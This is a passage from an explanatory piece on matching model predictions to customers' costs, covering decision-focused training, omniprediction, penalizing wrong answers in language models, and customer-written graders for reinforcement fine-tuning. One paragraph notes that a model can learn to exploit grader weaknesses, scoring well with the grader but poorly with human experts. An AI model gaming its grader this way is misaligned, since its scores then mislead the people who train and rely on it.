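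This agrees with Liu's account of when the approach works. Decision-focused training can beat prediction-focused training when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. When the model can match that process, decision-focused training tends to learn more slowly because it discards information. For example, Y flags a person whether the forecast is 3% or 60%, so its decision loss treats those two forecasts as identical.

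Autor and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this. They used large networks with plenty left to learn about the images, so the weakened incentive to learn may have hurt performance more than the focus on the threshold helped. A small model with little spare capacity may benefit more from that focus. This explanation fits both sets of findings, but neither work tests it directly, and weighted log loss is not the same as decision loss. A vendor can find out which approach works better for its own product by training both ways and comparing the customer's loss on held-out cases.

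Decision-focused training is also more demanding for the vendor, which must know the customer's decision and costs before it starts and may need a separate model for each customer. The decision loss jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to a parameter usually leaves every decision the same and doesn't show how to improve the model. Researchers therefore use smoother substitutes for the decision loss, which may not favour exactly the same model. The vendor also needs to know what the rejected action would have cost. For Y, that means finding out whether people the tool didn't flag were sick.

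Even a vendor that trains in the ordinary way can choose its training data with the customer's decisions in mind. In Liu's two-route example, more data from conditions where the choice is obvious improves the forecast but not the driver's decisions. A vendor with money to label a few hundred more cases for Y should therefore look for people whose risk is near 2%.

### One model for many customers

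A vendor may not know its future customers' losses, and training a model for each one is expensive. An omnipredictor, an idea introduced in 2022, is a single model whose probabilities work for a whole family of losses. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, give the definition. The vendor fixes a family of losses and a set of rival models. For every loss in the family, the omnipredictor must satisfy

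expected loss from acting on its probabilities ≤ lowest expected loss of any rival + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Acting on the probabilities means taking the action that would be best if they were true, which for a yes-or-no flag is the threshold rule. This step needs no data and no retraining. The best rival can be different for each loss, so the omnipredictor has to match the model that is best for X as well as the one that is best for Y.

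If the alternatives are settings A and B, the three-group screening tool meets the definition for X and Y with ε = 0. The two-group tool divided at A would need an ε of at least 0.56 false alarms per person, because Y loses 5,575 more with it than with setting B.

*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that matching every possible rival is roughly as hard as learning each person's true probability, which takes an impractical amount of data once there are more than a few inputs. Limiting the set of rivals makes the problem manageable.

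The original method relied on multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness. A multicalibrated model is calibrated overall and within each of many overlapping groups, such as women over 60 or smokers with asthma. The groups can also be defined using a rival model's predictions. Suppose the tool gives some people a 10% chance of disease, so Y flags them, but a rival leaves some of them alone. The rival does better only if fewer than one in 51 of the people it leaves alone are sick. In that case, the tool's 10% is far too high for the group "scored 10% and left alone by the rival", and multicalibration rules that out. The same reasoning works for other losses, although the definition of multicalibration doesn't involve losses.

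### What omniprediction costs

Early methods needed a great deal of data. For one of them, the number of cases grew as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the error tolerance, compared with 1/ε² for minimizing a single loss. Halving the tolerance therefore took about 1,000 times as much data instead of four times. Okoroafor and colleagues reduced the requirement almost to that of a single loss by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition, roughly that the probabilities be right on average among all the people below any given threshold.

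Their method produces a randomized model, which could give the same patient different probabilities on different occasions. Gibbs and Tibshirani designed a method that avoids this and needs about as little data. They also proved that going through multicalibration wastes data. Cutting the error to a tenth that way takes at least 300 times as much data, compared with about 100 times for the direct methods. The direct methods also did better in their tests on simulated data and sales forecasts.

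Customers may also care about different groups of people. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) imagine an intensive-care doctor and an actuary who use the same model to predict patients' outcomes but have different losses and different patients. The paper shows that a randomized model can serve many losses and many groups while the amount of data needed still grows at about 1/ε². For a model without randomness, it grows at about 1/ε³. The guarantee is looser for small groups, and the tolerance is ten times as wide for a group that makes up 1% of patients.

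The model itself can be simple. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) considers rival models that each add up a patient's measurements with their own weights. For yes-or-no outcomes, one weighted sum, with a curve that converts it into a probability, is enough to match all of them. Earlier work combined about 1/ε² sums. A tool that chooses between five diagnoses needs at most four sums. The result covers smooth losses such as log loss, but not all-or-nothing tables like X's and Y's, and the paper does not establish an efficient way to find the weights in general.

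### What the guarantee leaves out

An omnipredictor need not be calibrated. Moving any of its predictions towards the truth preserves its guarantee, so a vendor could correct only the predictions that are too low and leave the others too high. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to construct an omnipredictor whose average prediction is wrong by at least 25 percentage points. The construction relies on rivals that can barely predict the outcome, so real products are unlikely to be that far off. But a hospital could be promised decisions as good as any rival's and still badly misjudge how many sick patients to expect. If it plans staffing from the scores, it should ask for calibration as well.

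The promise also weakens when forecasts arrive one at a time and the world can change in any way between them. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that, in this setting, no forecaster can guarantee results close to the better of even two alternative forecasters on every bounded proper loss. On a scale where the worst loss per forecast is 1, some customer's total loss after 10,000 forecasts is at least 833 higher than it would have been with the better alternative. In the proof, that customer's threshold is chosen after the outcomes are known. If the vendor fixes a finite list of losses beforehand, known methods can make the average excess loss per forecast shrink towards zero.

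Omniprediction also can't repair a wrong label. Each loss in these definitions depends only on the prediction or action and the recorded outcome. An omnipredictor trained on medical spending in the health-risk case would serve every customer who cared about spending, whatever their cost ratio, but it would still rank sick people too low if little had been spent on their care. The definitions also don't cover a clinic whose false alarms do more harm as its appointments fill up, because the loss from one patient then depends on how many others the tool has flagged.

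### Instructing a language model

Most chatbots return text without a probability, so their users have no score to apply a threshold to. A business that deploys a chatbot can instead describe its costs in the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, but models follow such instructions poorly, as the earlier tests of stated penalties showed.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. Moon tested small open models at a fixed confidence threshold of 75%. They abstained on average 24% of the time when the rule gave penalties in points, and 35% and 10% of the time for two paraphrases of the rule. The rate was 55% when the prompt permitted abstention but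 gave no threshold. Even when Moon told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, changing the threshold barely affected whether they gave it, so poor estimates of their own accuracy are not the only problem.

A separate filter, which releases an answer only if the model's adjusted confidence is high enough, needs graded examples for calibration. Moon varied the number of examples for one open model, OLMo 3 7B, at a threshold of 75%. With 100 graded questions, the system lost 0.042 points per question, which was worse than refusing every question. With 200 it gained 0.023, and with 2,540 it gained 0.036. A few hundred suitable examples may therefore be enough for a filter to break even.

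### Training a language model on the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also put the penalty into training. Their method gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They used different penalties to train versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult mathematics problems. The table shows what three versions would be worth to customers with different penalties for a wrong answer, calculated from the paper's results.

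| Per 100 problems | Trained with no penalty | Trained with a penalty of 1 | Trained with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6 | 87.6 | 62.9 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 0 | 89 | 88 | 63 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 1 | 77 | 81 | 60 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 4 | 43 | 63 | 52 |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 10 | −25 | 25 | 35 |

The version trained with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and gave up only one right answer per 100 problems. The version trained with the heavier penalty made even fewer errors but abstained on a third of the problems, which is worthwhile only for customers who lose a lot from mistakes.

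Too large a penalty can make a model useless. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained every time. Another model, trained with a penalty of 10, abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles for a while before it recovered. A penalty that correctly describes the customer's costs can be a poor training signal, as with the 99 to 1 weight on X-rays.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared language models trained on the penalty for errors with a model trained to state its confidence, so that a customer could ignore any answer below a cutoff. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the penalty-trained models did better when they did, especially when the penalty was high. Autor and colleagues found the opposite for images. One possible reason is that an image classifier normally outputs probabilities, while a language model has to learn to report its confidence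 and may do it badly.

A vendor would prefer to sell one model that adapts to each customer's penalty. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model, its behavior shifted only weakly in the right direction as the stated penalty changed, and it didn't match the specialized versions. Moon's attempts to train models to follow a stated threshold had mixed results. At a threshold of 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, OLMo 3 did no better than if it had refused every question. The same training took Qwen2.5-7B from losing 0.054 points per question to gaining 0.088, though Moon trained it only once.

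A customer can also use specialized models in sequence. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each problem first to the model most likely to abstain, and whenever a model abstained, they passed the problem to one that abstains less. This got 90.0% of the mathematics problems right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. But the last model in the chain hardly ever abstains, so most of the other 10% would be wrong answers. A customer with a high penalty for wrong answers should end the chain earlier and send the remaining problems to a person.

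### Customer-written graders

Reinforcement fine-tuning lets customers train a vendor's language model using their own scoring rule. The model answers the customer's questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the grader can be a short Python program, another language model with scoring instructions, or a formula that combines several scores.

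OpenAI's graders return a score from 0 to 1, which is enough to express a penalty. The user with a penalty of 4 could award 1 for a right answer, 0.8 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model has more than an 80% chance of being right.

The grading formula has to match the customer's loss, and it is easy to choose one that doesn't. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model extracts a name and an email address, and the grader averages the two scores, so an answer with the right name and the wrong address scores 0.5. That answer may be worth nothing to a business that needs the address to contact the person. Multiplying the two scores would reflect this better, because the answer would score 0.

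A model can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the grader. OpenAI advises customers to watch for models that score highly with the grader but poorly with human experts. It recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, because a pass-or-fail score gives the model less information to learn from. Gradual scores can misrepresent the customer's losses when a nearly right answer does as much damage as a wrong one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* adds that the method works best when experts working independently agree on the answers.

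OpenAI is closing this route. Under its published schedule, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft's documentation page *reinforcement fine tuning* lists the method as generally available for OpenAI's o4-mini and in private preview for GPT-5. The software company Tessl reported that managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude was still available through cloud services after OpenAI's announcement. However, managed fine-tuning often means training on example answers, which doesn't by itself let the customer state a penalty.

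A customer that trains its costs into a vendor's model also depends on how long the vendor keeps that model available. OpenAI's fine-tuned models stop working when it retires their base model, so fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will stop working when OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A customer that keeps its penalty in its own filter can use the same penalty with the next model, but it will need new graded answers to recalibrate the filter.
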